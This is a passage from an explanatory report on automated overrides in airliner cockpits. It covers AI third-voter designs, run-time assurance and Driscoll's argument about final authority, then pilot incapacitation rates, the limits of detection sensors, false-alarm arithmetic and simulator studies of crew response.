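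The 43% is thus an informed forecast about a finished version of the concept and does not describe the prototype that pilots used in the simulator. It may also be too high, because some of the specialists belonged to organisations developing the system, and people who already know how an accident happened can easily overrate a remedy. Aviation professionals found the concept promising, but their evaluation does not show how often the override would act correctly.

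### Comparing where the pilot and the machine look

Air-Guardian, which Daniela Rus's group at MIT presented in 2023, intervenes when the pilot's attention diverges from that of a neural network. The network steers from camera images, and the software maps which parts of each image most influence its steering. The software builds a comparable map for the pilot from eye tracking, or from a second network that imitates a pilot. The pilot's commands go through as long as the two maps agree.

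The group tested the system on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real four-rotor small drone. It reported that Air-Guardian was particularly effective when too much information had distracted the pilot. The tests were navigation tasks with one pilot, far simpler than work in an airline cockpit. The results therefore support using such a system to spot distraction more than using it to settle a dispute within a crew.

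Air-Guardian compares the pilot's attention with the network's and gives the machine control when they differ. But a difference alone cannot show which of them is at fault. The pilot may be looking at another aircraft that the network has missed. Comparing attention would also be weak protection against a pilot who intends to crash, because that pilot may still be looking in the right place.

None of these designs contains a real vote among two pilots and a computer. Each of them assigns the last word in advance.

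| Design | What starts a takeover | Who prevails in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's autopilot | A pilot, a sensor or the ground | The machine |
| SAFEE | A request from the threat-assessment system | The captain, with exceptions for time pressure and incapacitation |
| Pilot-incapacity patent | A sensor reading that the system judges serious enough | Unspecified in the abstract |
| Third Pilot | Signs that the crew is incapacitated | The crew until then, the machine afterwards |
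| Air-Guardian | A mismatch between two attention maps | The machine |

### Run-time assurance

Another family of designs, called run-time assurance, does not require deciding who is right. A simple, verified monitor checks a less trusted controller and switches to a safe backup when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that the controller can be a person, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network. The monitor evaluates the controller's command using the aircraft's current state. If the command is safe, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the system modifies or replaces it.

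An aircraft can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. Similarly, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

A simple case shows how engineers calculate that point. An aircraft over flat ground is at height *h* and sinking at speed *v*. If it can accelerate upwards at no more than *a*, it will lose another *v*²/(2*a*) of height before it stops sinking. If the system also takes a time *t* to react, the aircraft is recoverable only while

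*h* > *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt*.

For a descent of 3,500 feet a minute, a gentle pull-up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity and a two-second delay, the right-hand side is about 330 feet. In such a descent from 38,000 feet, a monitor that waited as long as it safely could would not act for more than ten minutes. It would have to act much earlier over mountains, because an airliner may be unable to climb as fast as the ground rises. In real systems, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present position and intervene before the simulated path becomes unsafe.

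This method has a large practical advantage for an AI system because engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the backup are safe. The proof does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex. A run-time monitor could limit a captain, a first officer and an AI system in the same way, without assessing anyone's fitness or motives.

The guarantee covers only the limits that engineers have written down, and it fails if the aircraft behaves very differently from their model. An aircraft running out of fuel over an ocean would break no terrain limit until it was too late. The designers must also decide when the system should return control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return it as soon as the danger has passed from "latched" systems that wait for a separate release. Returning control immediately suits a pilot who was briefly distracted, but a pilot having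 a seizure may repeat the same dangerous command at once. A latched system avoids that, but someone must decide who may release the latch.

An off switch raises the same problem. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, lets the pilot interrupt it or turn it off. This doesn't reduce the protection for a pilot who has fainted, but a pilot who wants to crash can disable the system.

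### Capacity-based shared control

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, base the division of control on how much room the aircraft has left to manoeuvre. A control surface can move only so far. If a command uses *u* of a maximum *u*max, the remaining fraction is

*c* = 1 − |*u*| / *u*max.

When a fault uses up this reserve of movement, the pilot takes over from the autopilot. In another version, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts how closely it follows the planned path. Following the path less closely leaves more movement in reserve.

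Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tried the takeover version with a joystick in a simulation. A severe fault occurred after 50 seconds. An alarm told them to take over immediately, after 1.1 seconds (when the reserve measure indicated they should), or after 5.5 seconds. The table gives the average size of the tracking error over the run and the jump in error when they took over. Lower numbers are better.

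| Who flew after the fault | Tracking error | Jump at the handover |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot throughout | 478 | – |
| The person, after an immediate alarm | 354 | 82 |
| The person, after the reserve-based alarm | 348 | 26 |
| The person, after the late alarm | 383 | 216 |

The reserve-based alarm gave the smoothest handover, but its small advantage in tracking error over the immediate alarm was not significant. With a milder fault and only three participants, it did not clearly improve the handover. The experiment also tested the reverse of an override, with the person taking over from the machine after a fault.

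The reserve could help a third voter decide how long it can safely wait for the pilots to agree, but it would be a poor guide to who is at fault. Full deflection reduces *c* to zero whether the pilot is convulsing against the stick or correctly pulling up to clear a ridge. The smooth descent of Germanwings 9525 would have left a large reserve.

### Whoever decides what the situation is

Every design so far depends on a judgement that there is a threat, an illness or a mismatch, or that a limit has been crossed. Driscoll and colleagues base their main objection on this dependence. They wrote about a ground crew that could take control of a single-pilot airliner, and Driscoll extends the argument to onboard automation.

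Before a system can override a dangerous crew, something must decide that the crew is dangerous. If the system decides, it has final authority, because it can take control whenever it reaches that conclusion. If the crew can reject the conclusion, the crew has final authority, and a dangerous crew will reject it. Giving authority to the crew in some situations and to the system in others does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide which situation applied. Designers therefore have to choose who has final authority when they design the system, and that choice lasts for the life of the design.

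One design therefore cannot protect against both a rogue crew and a rogue overriding system, and Driscoll and colleagues allow no exceptions to this. They also question whether people on the ground would be more trustworthy than pilots, since they would not face certain death and could crash more than one aircraft.

The argument is convincing when there are two sides, but two pilots and a computer make three. A two-out-of-three rule gives final authority to any two who agree, and it escapes the dilemma as long as only one of the three is dangerous at a time. The first officer and the computer can outvote a dangerous captain, and the two pilots can outvote a dangerous computer. The rule is still fixed at design time, as Driscoll and colleagues require.

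Driscoll and colleagues come close to this answer when they consider adding redundant ground crews. Each crew would need to be fully independent, with its own communication link to the aircraft, and Driscoll doubts that this would be economically viable. A vote on board avoids the cost of extra people, but the three voters must still be kept independent.

Majority voting among two pilots and a computer fails when one pilot is unconscious, asleep in a rest area or locked out of the cockpit, because a disagreement between the remaining pilot and the computer has no majority. The design must still give one of them final authority. This matters most for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can wait to be alone, as the Germanwings co-pilot did until the captain left the cockpit. A seizure happens at random, so it will only occasionally happen while a pilot is alone.

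A further problem arises if the computer can declare a pilot unfit and cancel that pilot's vote. It could disqualify both pilots and become the only voter, which would give it final authority under any voting rule. Requiring the other pilot to agree before a pilot loses a vote would prevent this, but the computer could not then disqualify a dangerous pilot who was alone with it.

The votes must also pass through a voting unit, and a failure there can defeat three healthy voters. Let *r* be the chance that a given pilot is issuing dangerous commands in a given hour, *c* the chance that the computer is, and *v* the chance that the voting unit fails dangerously. If the failures are independent and rare, and any two bad voters are enough to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster is approximately

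*r*² + 2*rc* + *v*.

The term *r*² covers two bad pilots, and 2*rc* covers one bad pilot together with a bad computer. If *r* and *c* are each one in ten million, the two terms total three in a hundred trillion. A voting unit that just meets the one-in-a-billion requirement would add about 33,000 times as much risk. Once the vote works, then, most of the remaining risk lies in the voting unit. The numbers are illustrative, but this conclusion is robust for random failures. Attackers break the assumption of independence on which the calculation depends.

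The two-out-of-three rule therefore gives final authority to whatever device counts the votes, determines who is present and carries out the result, not simply to the AI system. A simple device could do this and would be easier to verify than an AI system. But designers would have to protect it at least as carefully as any of the voters.

### How far an override must reach

To secure an aircraft, an override decided by vote would have to cover not only the stick but also every other system whose misuse can cause a catastrophe. Driscoll suspects that supporters of such overrides have thought mainly about the path from the stick and pedals to the control surfaces.

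Driscoll and colleagues sketch two ways to extend that reach. In one, central override boxes have a separate wire to every point where they might need to intervene. They call this design the "Porcupine" because the boxes might not have enough surface for all the connections. In the other, the boxes send messages over a new network to small control units inside each system. Both designs need at least three boxes wherever neither "on" nor "off" is always safe, and may need a fourth to tolerate a Byzantine fault.

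Aircraft designers keep important systems separate so that one failure does not spread. An override that can command all of them would connect them again. A fault in it could send wrong commands to several systems at once and look like a coordinated attack. Aviation's strictest development standard, Level A, applies to equipment whose failure could be catastrophic. Driscoll and colleagues argue that an override would have to meet an even stricter standard, which they call "Level A+".

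An override would also give attackers a new way to interfere with the aircraft. Software that only advises the crew can do limited damage because a pilot has to act on the advice, but an intruder who gained control of an override could act directly. The risk is greatest for designs that accept commands from the ground, such as Boeing's. Driscoll and colleagues report that people have impersonated air traffic controllers by radio, with 18 cases in Britain in 1999. Encryption can protect a command link, but it adds delay, and countries, manufacturers and airlines would have to agree on who holds the keys.

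A third voter that ran entirely on board would not need a live command link, but it would still need maintenance and data updates from outside the aircraft. If an attacker corrupted only the computer's decisions, voting would limit the damage because two healthy pilots could outvote it. Voting would not help if the attacker reached the voting unit or the override connections, because those act after the votes are cast.

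Driscoll and colleagues estimate that replacing 20 first officers with six people on the ground would save about $70,000 in salary per aircraft each year, plus 70% of the cost of benefits, and they doubt that this would pay for the equipment. An AI system that joins two pilots as a third voter would save no salaries, so its safety benefit would have to justify the whole expense. New aircraft would be cheaper to equip than existing ones, partly because they increasingly use electronic controls that an override could operate through software.

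Designers can reduce the cost and the danger by connecting the voting computer to fewer systems. If it were connected only to the flight controls, it could still stop a pilot with active incapacitation, such as convulsions, from putting the aircraft into a dive. It would offer much less protection against a healthy pilot who meant harm, because that pilot could use other systems.

### The case for machine authority

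Giving a machine final authority is risky, but it does not follow that giving it to a person is always safer. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human-machine systems, examined a decision that a person may have too little time to make.

During take-off, an airliner passes a decision speed called V1. If the crew begins braking after V1, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, so the usual rule is to continue. If an engine alarm sounds just before V1, the pilot has perhaps a second to judge whether it is false, and at 140 knots the aircraft covers about 72 metres in that time.

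Inagaki used a probabilistic model to compare having the pilot or the computer decide whether to continue or abort a takeoff, and found that neither was always better. The pilot should decide well below V1, the takeoff decision speed, but the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

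The accuracy figures from the voting examples show why time matters. Suppose a pilot is right 99% of the time and a computer 95%, but the computer answers instantly. If a late answer counts as wrong, the pilot is right and in time with probability 0.99*t*, where *t* is the pilot's chance of deciding in time. The computer does better when *t* is below 0.95/0.99, or about 96%. In practice, a late decision is not always wrong, because the take-off continues if the crew does nothing, and continuing may be correct. Even so, a less accurate computer can be the better choice when the pilot is likely to be slow.

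A case like this also shows how little authority a machine may need. The switch from pilot to computer depends on speed, which an aircraft can measure, and for a few seconds the computer chooses between two known actions. The machine still has final authority during those seconds, by the reasoning of Driscoll and colleagues, but a fault or an attack could misdirect that authority only then. A computer that could declare a captain unfit would have much more power and would rely on a much less certain measurement.

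Inagaki's model assumes that designers know how reliable the alarm is, how often pilots hesitate and how much harm each mistake would cause. It also treats the crew as a single decision-maker. The model cannot predict how two pilots would behave if they knew the computer could decide for them, or whether they would leave hard decisions to it.

Daniela Schmid and Neville Stanton approached the question of authority through hazard analysis. They applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to pilot incapacitation and to homicide-suicide, in which a pilot kills everyone aboard, on a future airliner with a reduced crew. STPA begins with a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. Analysts then ask how each command could create a hazard if no one gives it, if someone gives it when they should not, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if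 it lasts too long or stops too soon.

When only one pilot is in the cockpit, a design that always waits for the pilot's consent leaves the aircraft unprotected if that pilot is unconscious or hostile. Some other controller, on board or on the ground, must be able to act without that consent. This supports giving a machine the authority to take over, but it also creates hazards, such as taking control from a healthy pilot or returning it to one who has only partly recovered.

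STPA can find dangers that arise when every component works as designed, which a count of component failures would miss. But its findings depend on the analysts' control diagram, and it does not estimate how often each danger will occur. An analysis of a reduced crew also cannot settle whether two pilots need a third voter, since the second pilot already provides much of the protection that a reduced crew lacks. Most importantly, STPA can produce a requirement that a takeover begin promptly when a pilot is unfit and never when a pilot is well, but only tests of real detectors can show whether any of them is accurate enough to meet it.

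## How well pilot incapacitation can be detected

To take over promptly from unfit pilots and never from fit ones, an AI system must be able to tell them apart. A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how often pilots become incapacitated. In-flight incapacitation is so rare that most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is right almost all the time.

### How often it happens

Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, used sickness notifications, in-flight incident reports and death certificates to count every incapacitation they could trace among 16,145 professional pilots with British licences in 2004. They found 36 incapacitations and four sudden deaths, a combined rate of 0.25% a year. Half of the 36 involved the heart or the blood supply to the brain. Men in their 60s had five times the risk of men in their 40s. The few cases that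 happened in flight were mostly psychiatric, including two panic attacks in the same pilot six months apart.

American researchers looked only at events in flight. They found 39 incapacitations and 11 impairments, in which a pilot could still do some duties, on 47 airline flights from 1993 to 1998. According to the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, these events seriously affected safety on seven flights and led to two non-fatal accidents. Evans and Radcliffe point out that neither accident had a strictly medical cause, since one involved fatigue and the other an unsuitable contact lens. The 39 incapacitations amount to 0.45 per million flight hours.

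In a 1991 worldwide survey of airline pilots cited by Rutten and colleagues, stomach or bowel trouble accounted for 58% of incapacitations, earache from a blocked ear for 14%, and faintness or weakness for 8.5%. About 42% happened en route, 18% in the climb, 17% in the descent and 11% on the ramp. Pilots thought safety had definitely suffered in 3% of cases and might have suffered in another 45%. A pilot with food poisoning can usually tell a colleague, so a detector matters mainly for the minority who cannot report their condition or do not recognise it.

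Published rates differ enormously because researchers count different things.

| What the rate covers | Cases per million hours |
|---|---|
| British pilots, on and off duty, over all 8,760 hours of the year | 0.29 |
| The same cases, over an assumed 700 flight hours a year | 3.6 |
| US airline pilots, in flight, 1993–1998 | 0.45 |
| Sudden and complete incapacitation, ages 25–44 (estimate) | 0.001–0.06 |
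| Sudden and complete incapacitation, ages 55–64 (estimate) | 0.06–1.04 |
| Takeovers from a totally incapacitated colleague, as European pilots recall them | 100 |

The two age-based estimates come from Rutten and colleagues. The lower figure in each range is based on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population, and the upper figure on hospital admissions, both adjusted for pilots' better health. The rate in the last row is more than 200 times the US rate, partly because many of the pilots surveyed counted a colleague who had fallen asleep as incapacitated.

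*Cardiac Inflight Incapacitations of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Mills and Hathaway, 2018) notes that incapacitations during take-off or landing often go unreported if another pilot takes over. The FAA later published *Medically Related Pilot Incapacitation Event Data Pathways for Safety Assurance* (Collins, Gawron and Reinhart, 2024), which used interviews with airline staff to establish how incapacitations reach the agency's records.

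### The 1% rule

Aviation authorities use medical examinations to try to keep high-risk pilots out of the cockpit. Under the "1% rule", a pilot with a known condition may fly in a two-pilot crew if the chance of incapacitation over the next year is at most 1%. This limit comes from converting the one-in-a-million hourly risk in ICAO's planning rule to a yearly risk. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, and 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 is 1%.

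The British rate of 0.25% a year works out to 0.29 per million hours when spread over every hour of the year, including time off duty. That is close to the American in-flight figure. Dividing the same rate by 700 flight hours gives 3.6 per million, which overstates the risk in the air because it treats every case as if it happened on duty. The higher figure is still useful for judging detectors because it favours them, since a larger share of alarms are real when pilots fall ill more often.

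The 1% rule also depends on the second pilot. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone in cruise while the other sleeps. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that regulators would need a new way to assess medical risk before allowing eMCO. The rule would still apply if an AI system joined two awake pilots as a third decision-maker.

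Medical examinations cannot remove the need to detect incapacitation in flight. Rutten and colleagues attribute 50 to 70% of in-flight incapacitations to stomach, headache, ear and sinus problems that examiners cannot predict. They also estimate that examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. DeJohn and colleagues found that pilots' recorded heart conditions did not reliably identify who would become incapacitated, and that treated high blood pressure was more common among pilots who had no in-flight incapacitation. They identified 173 US airline pilots who became incapacitated in flight between 1995 and 2015. Heart problems caused 23 of these cases, nine of them fatal.

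### What each method measures

*Pilot Medical Monitoring* (Reston, Vasquez and colleagues, 2022), written at the US research organisation MITRE for the FAA, reviews sensors for six conditions: sudden cardiac death, epileptic seizure, stroke, sleep, hypoxia (lack of oxygen) and acute pain. It scores each method from 1 to 5 for maturity (how close it is to a product that airlines could use) and for validity (where researchers have shown it to be accurate). Most methods scored 3 or less for validity, so at best they had been shown to be accurate outside aviation. Two that scored 5 were cockpit oxygen sensors, which test the air, and seat sensors, which can register that a pilot in severe pain has left the seat.

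This table compares the main detection methods by the pilot's behaviour rather than by diagnosis. The comparison is a judgement based on what each method measures, because no trial has compared them all in a cockpit.

| Method | Passive incapacitation | Subtle incapacitation | Active incapacitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, breathing and blood oxygen | Good for a stopped heart, poor for sleep | Good for low oxygen, poor for most other causes | Poor, because stress and effort cause similar changes |
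| Eye and face cameras | Good for closed eyes or a slumped head | Some signs of drowsiness or stroke | Poor if the face moves out of view |
| Brain signals | Promising for sleep and unconsciousness | Promising for low oxygen and drowsiness | Can show a seizure, but movement disturbs the signal |
| Posture, movement and grip | Good for a slumped pilot or an empty seat | Some strokes, after a delay | Good for convulsions |
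| Response prompts | Good, after a delay | Poor if the pilot can still answer | Good only if the pilot cannot answer |
| Control inputs and flight path | Poor while the autopilot is flying normally | Only once errors affect the flight | Good for harmful inputs, whatever their cause |

Heart and breathing sensors are best at detecting death. One wearable defibrillator treats a heart rate below 10 beats a minute, measured over 16 seconds, as a sign that the heart has stopped. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute on approach would lose about 190 feet in those 16 seconds. A loose sensor can produce the same low reading, and vibration disturbs both electrical and optical sensors. Hospitals already struggle with false alarms, even with patients who are lying still.

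Less extreme changes are harder to interpret. For example, a pilot's heart slows during both sleep and relaxation. Reston and colleagues describe a simulator study between 2 and 6 a.m. in which some pilots fell asleep. Heart rates differed between the first and last five minutes but not significantly over the whole flight, so the researchers had no clear threshold for sleep.

Blood oxygen is a better measure of hypoxia. Under US naval guidance, a saturation of 94% or more is normal and anything below 87% is a high concern, even if the pilot has no symptoms yet. Hypoxia can also disable both pilots at once, which makes it a common-cause failure of the two human voters. A cockpit oxygen sensor doesn't depend on either pilot's judgement, though a crew may ignore its alarm.

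**Eyes and face.** Cameras can measure how often the eyes close, where the pilot looks and how the pupils change. Sunglasses, changing light and naturally droopy eyelids can interfere with these measurements. A fixed camera cannot record the eyes when the pilot turns away, and a head-mounted one is uncomfortable to wear for hours. Cameras can also check for the drooping on one side of the face that a stroke may cause. In a 2020 review that Reston and colleagues cite, the accuracy of automated tests of facial nerves ranged from 49.9% to 95.5%, and none of the tests were in clinical use.

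**Brain signals.** Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. It is the standard way to identify epilepsy, and it can distinguish deeper sleep from wakefulness. The first stage of sleep looks much like relaxed wakefulness, which makes the earliest and most useful warning of sleep the hardest to obtain. EEG has a clear advantage in detecting subtle incapacitation, since in one study of hypoxia it detected changes that many pilots could not feel.

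EEG is difficult to turn into cockpit equipment because good contact often requires gel and many electrodes, and muscle movement and electromagnetic fields corrupt the signal. Rutten and colleagues note that the bispectral index, an EEG measure of how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, was not designed to detect unconsciousness and would take considerable time and testing to adapt. An alternative, which uses infrared light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood, resists interference better but responds slowly and misses small changes.

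Seat sensors can detect when the occupant has slumped or left. A wristband can detect convulsions from movement and changes in the skin caused by sweating. US regulators have cleared one such wristband for people with epilepsy, but its makers do not intend it for detecting seizures without convulsions or for use during physical activity, which can cause false alarms.

Pressure sensors on the controls could show whether a pilot has let go or is gripping unusually hard. In cruise, however, a healthy pilot may not touch the stick for hours, and holding a control does not prove that a pilot is fit. Rutten and colleagues cite the 2003 Waterfall train crash in Australia, in which a foot pedal stayed pressed although the driver was incapacitated.

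The simplest test for incapacitation is to ask the pilot to do something. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks switch use and displays "PILOT RESPONSE" after a set period of inactivity. The message does not appear below 20,000 feet, in a climb or with the flaps out, so the monitor offers no protection in the phases of flight when an unresponsive pilot is most dangerous.

More frequent prompts would shorten the delay but interrupt a busy crew. Pilots can also come to answer them automatically, as train drivers have with theirs. The main weakness of prompts is that a confused pilot can often still respond. ICAO's "two communication" rule has the same weakness, because a disoriented but talkative captain passes it. Human colleagues can judge whether an answer makes sense, but even they took an average of 1.5 minutes to notice subtle incapacitation in a 1971 simulation.

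**Control inputs and the flight path.** Software can compare what a pilot does with what the situation seems to require. This is the only method in the table that directly detects the danger a third voter would have to stop. It could flag a hard nose-down input during a seizure, or a selected altitude below the surrounding mountains, without any data on the pilot's body.

This method compares the pilot's actions with a calculated "correct" action, but Reston and colleagues warn that the aircraft sensors used in the calculation may be faulty. A healthy pilot who rightly distrusts a false airspeed reading would then look incapacitated. The method can also be slow, because an unconscious pilot causes no deviation while the autopilot follows the planned route. According to FAA slides (2022), Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls a fighter jet up to avoid hitting the ground, uses no data directly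 from the pilot. The slides propose combining aircraft and pilot data, so that one could cover cases the other misses.

### Tests on patients, sleepers and actors

Researchers can't safely induce strokes in pilots, so they test detectors on hospital patients or on stand-ins such as tired pilots. The examples below come from the reviews by Reston and Rutten and their colleagues.

| What researchers tested | Who took part | Result | Was it real incapacitation? |
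|---|---|---|---|
| An Airbus monitor of switch use | 28 pilots on 28 flights | Switch use alone could not reliably assess impairment | No, fatigue |
| A headset that passes a weak signal through the head | 57 people with severe strokes, 26 with minor strokes and 79 healthy adults | 93% sensitivity for telling severe strokes from minor ones | Yes, but in patients |
| Machine-learning analysis of speech | 80 people who had had strokes | 93% sensitivity and 79% accuracy | Yes, but in an emergency room |
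| A wrist sensor for uneven arm movement | Hospital patients | The maker claims it detects 65% of strokes within 30 minutes and 94% within 80 | Yes, but in patients |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test catches. The 93% figures come from easier tasks than detecting incapacitation in a cockpit. The headset result is for judging how severe a stroke is, and the headset's developers did not report how well it distinguishes minor strokes from good health. The speech test requires a patient to cooperate for up to four minutes. Even if the wrist sensor's figures are accurate, its delay is longer than the descent and landing of many flights.

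Machine learning has also been useful in studies of hypoxia, or lack of oxygen, in which researchers used several classification programs to analyse EEG recordings from a dry-electrode headset. Hypoxia is a real cause of incapacitation and is convenient to study because laboratories can induce it gradually. However, success with hypoxia does not show that the same program would recognise a stroke or a psychosis. Acted incapacitation is an even weaker substitute, because an actor can go silent or push the controls the wrong way but cannot reproduce the heart rhythm or brain activity of a seizure.

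Incapacitation is too rare for real cases to show quickly how well a detector works. At 0.45 cases per million flight hours, a fleet flying 30 million hours a year would have about 13 or 14 cases a year. A detector would have to catch 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches more than 95% of cases. That would take more than four years even if airlines fitted the whole fleet, and the 59 cases would involve very different illnesses.

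Rutten and colleagues concluded in November 2024 that no single measurement reliably detects every type of incapacitation, and recommended combining several. In July 2025 Simons and colleagues wrote that reliable algorithms for detecting in-flight incapacitation were not yet available. *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) called for experiments to choose the best indicators and alarm thresholds.

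Combining sensors involves the same trade-off as combining the triggers of Boeing's anti-hijacking autopilot. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of cases, together they catch 99% when either one can set off the alarm, but they also produce more false alarms. If both are needed to set off the alarm, they catch only 81%. Sensors on the same pilot will rarely be fully independent, since turbulence can disturb a heart sensor and an EEG headset at the same time.

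Rutten and colleagues warn that European data-protection law, national rules on medical confidentiality and pilots' refusal could prevent airlines from monitoring vital signs at all. Monitoring control inputs would probably raise fewer objections, because airliners already record those inputs.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The rarity of incapacitation limits what any detector can achieve. Take the high estimate of 0.25% a year over 700 flight hours:

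0.0025 / 700 = 3.6 cases per million pilot hours.

Suppose a detector never misses a case and raises one false alarm every 10,000 hours. In a million hours it would raise 100 false alarms and 3.6 true ones, so when an alarm sounded, the chance that the pilot was really incapacitated would be about 3%. A pilot who flew 700 hours a year might still think the detector was excellent, because he or she would get a false alarm only about once in 14 years.

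| False-alarm rate | False alarms per real case | Chance that an alarm is real | False alarms a year in a fleet of 10,000 airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 hours | 28 | 3.4% | 6,000 |
| One per million hours | 0.28 | 78% | 60 |

In the last column, each airliner is assumed to fly 3,000 hours a year with two monitored pilots. That fleet would have about 214 real cases. At the lower American rate of 0.45 cases per million hours, the first detector would produce at least 220 false alarms per real case and the second at least 2.2.

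Even the first detector would have to be far more accurate than anything in the stroke studies. If it checked the pilot once a minute, it could wrongly flag a healthy pilot only once in 600,000 checks, or 10,000 hours. A test that was wrong in 1% of checks would raise a false alarm about every hour and 40 minutes. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad readings in a row, but that delays detection. According to Rutten and colleagues, a pilot may have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before an algorithm can report it reliably.

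**Many false alarms are acceptable if the system only alerts the pilot.** A healthy pilot presses a button to confirm they are all right and carries on. With one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the fleet would have about 16 such interruptions a day, each lasting a few seconds. However, pilots may learn to dismiss the alert, or a confused pilot may dismiss a true one. Sending it to the other pilot as well would help with the second problem.

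An override needs a very low false-alarm rate, because a false alarm that locks a healthy pilot out of the controls in effect incapacitates that pilot. At one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the system would lock out healthy pilots 28 times as often as illness incapacitated pilots. At one per million hours, it would add as much risk as the 1% rule allows for a pilot's health. The second pilot could then keep the risk of a fatal accident to about one in a billion hours, as after a colleague's collapse, but only if that pilot, rather than the system, had full control and the same fault did not lock out both pilots.

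A false takeover might also last a long time. Reston and colleagues cautiously assume that a pilot who has been incapacitated does not return to duty on that flight. That is sensible after a seizure, but it means a loose heart sensor could keep a healthy pilot off duty for the rest of an ocean crossing.

Requiring the other pilot to confirm an alarm can make confirmed alarms much more reliable. If the other pilot confirms 99% of true alarms and 1% of false ones, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 3.4% before confirmation to 78% after it, the same improvement as making the detector's false alarms 100 times rarer. If automation bias leads the other pilot to confirm half of the false alarms, the chance rises only to about 7%. Confirmation is therefore useful only if the other pilot checks the colleague instead of trusting the alarm.

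Consulting the detector only when the pilots are in conflict would also help. Suppose that one in ten pilots who fight a colleague for the controls is incapacitated, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pilots. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be real. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows why a detector too unreliable to watch pilots all day might still help to settle a dispute.

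False alarms are at least easy to measure. Airlines could run a detector without connecting it to anything and compare its output with what happened. Three million pilot hours without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one per million hours. The fleet in the table would accumulate that many hours in 18 days. An override would need a rate below one per billion hours if every mistake could be catastrophic, and demonstrating that would take the same fleet about 50 years.

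Regulators have not yet settled how many real cases a detector may miss. Rutten and colleagues treat a missed incapacitation as a "major" failure and allow one in 100,000 hours. That limit is oddly lenient when applied to medical cases alone, because they occur only 3.6 times per million hours and a detector that missed every one would still meet it. Simons and colleagues say that sudden unconsciousness in a lone pilot might instead be "catastrophic". The limit would then be one miss in a billion hours, or about one case in 3,600. Ries Simons contributed to both works, so the gap probably reflects how unsettled the question is more than a disagreement between research groups.

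Certification also depends on whether the system issues an alert or can override the pilot. Reston and colleagues expect that software able to control the aircraft could fall under Level A, the strictest development standard, while monitoring that only adds to safety might need much less scrutiny. An alert is therefore easier to build, test and approve.

### Why no sensor reveals intent

All these sensors measure the state of a body or the movement of a control, and pilots with different intentions can be in the same physical state. For example, the skin's electrical conductivity rises with emotional arousal, whether a pilot is planning a crash or fighting an engine fire. A calm attacker may produce normal readings.

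Reston and colleagues excluded psychological events such as panic attacks from their review, partly because the signs vary widely from person to person. A detection system would therefore probably need a baseline for each pilot. Even a perfect detector of distress would not identify the pilots who intend harm, because very few distressed pilots want to hurt anyone. Deliberate attacks are much rarer than illness, so a detector of hostile intent would produce far more false alarms per real case than an equally accurate detector of illness.

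A hostile pilot can also interfere with the equipment. If the system ignores missing signals, an attacker can defeat it by taking the wristband off, but if it treats them as incapacitation, a healthy pilot whose wristband slips could be denied control.

Physiological data can still help explain a dangerous input. Brain activity typical of a seizure would suggest that a pilot pushing the nose down is ill, and the crew would know to give medical help as well as free the controls. Normal readings would leave at least three possibilities: the pilot may be attacking the aircraft, making a mistake or avoiding a danger nobody else has seen.

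## What simulator and laboratory experiments show about pilots and automation

When a pilot becomes incapacitated in flight, the other pilot has to notice, decide whether to intervene and then fly the aircraft. Simulator experiments give a rough idea of how long this takes and how often it goes wrong, and laboratory studies show how people behave when a computer helps them make decisions. No cockpit trial has yet had two pilots and a computer vote on control inputs, so each experiment is relevant to only part of the proposal.

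### How crews respond to a failing colleague

Harper, Kidera and Cullen ran two simulator studies at United Airlines in the early 1970s, one on obvious, complete incapacitation and the other on subtle or partial incapacitation. Crews took 1.5 minutes on average to notice subtle incapacitation, long enough for an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute on approach to lose 1,050 feet. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) reports that a quarter of the sessions ended in simulated accidents. Crews that crashed objected that they would never have let it happen in a real aeroplane.

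Results were far better in the 1984 airline study behind ICAO's planning rule, where only 1 in 400 exercises without other problems ended in a crash. The crews were forewarned, which probably explains much of the difference, and training may explain some of the rest. According to ICAO's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, training can virtually eliminate the risk from a physically incapacitated pilot in a multi-pilot crew.

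The 1984 study also included 500 exercises that combined a pilot's incapacitation with the failure of a major aircraft system. DeJohn and colleagues report that observers expected eight of these to end in an accident. That is 1.6%, about six times the rate without a system failure. A third voter might therefore help most when the healthy pilot has another emergency to handle. However, a system failure could also deprive the computer of the data it needs to vote well.

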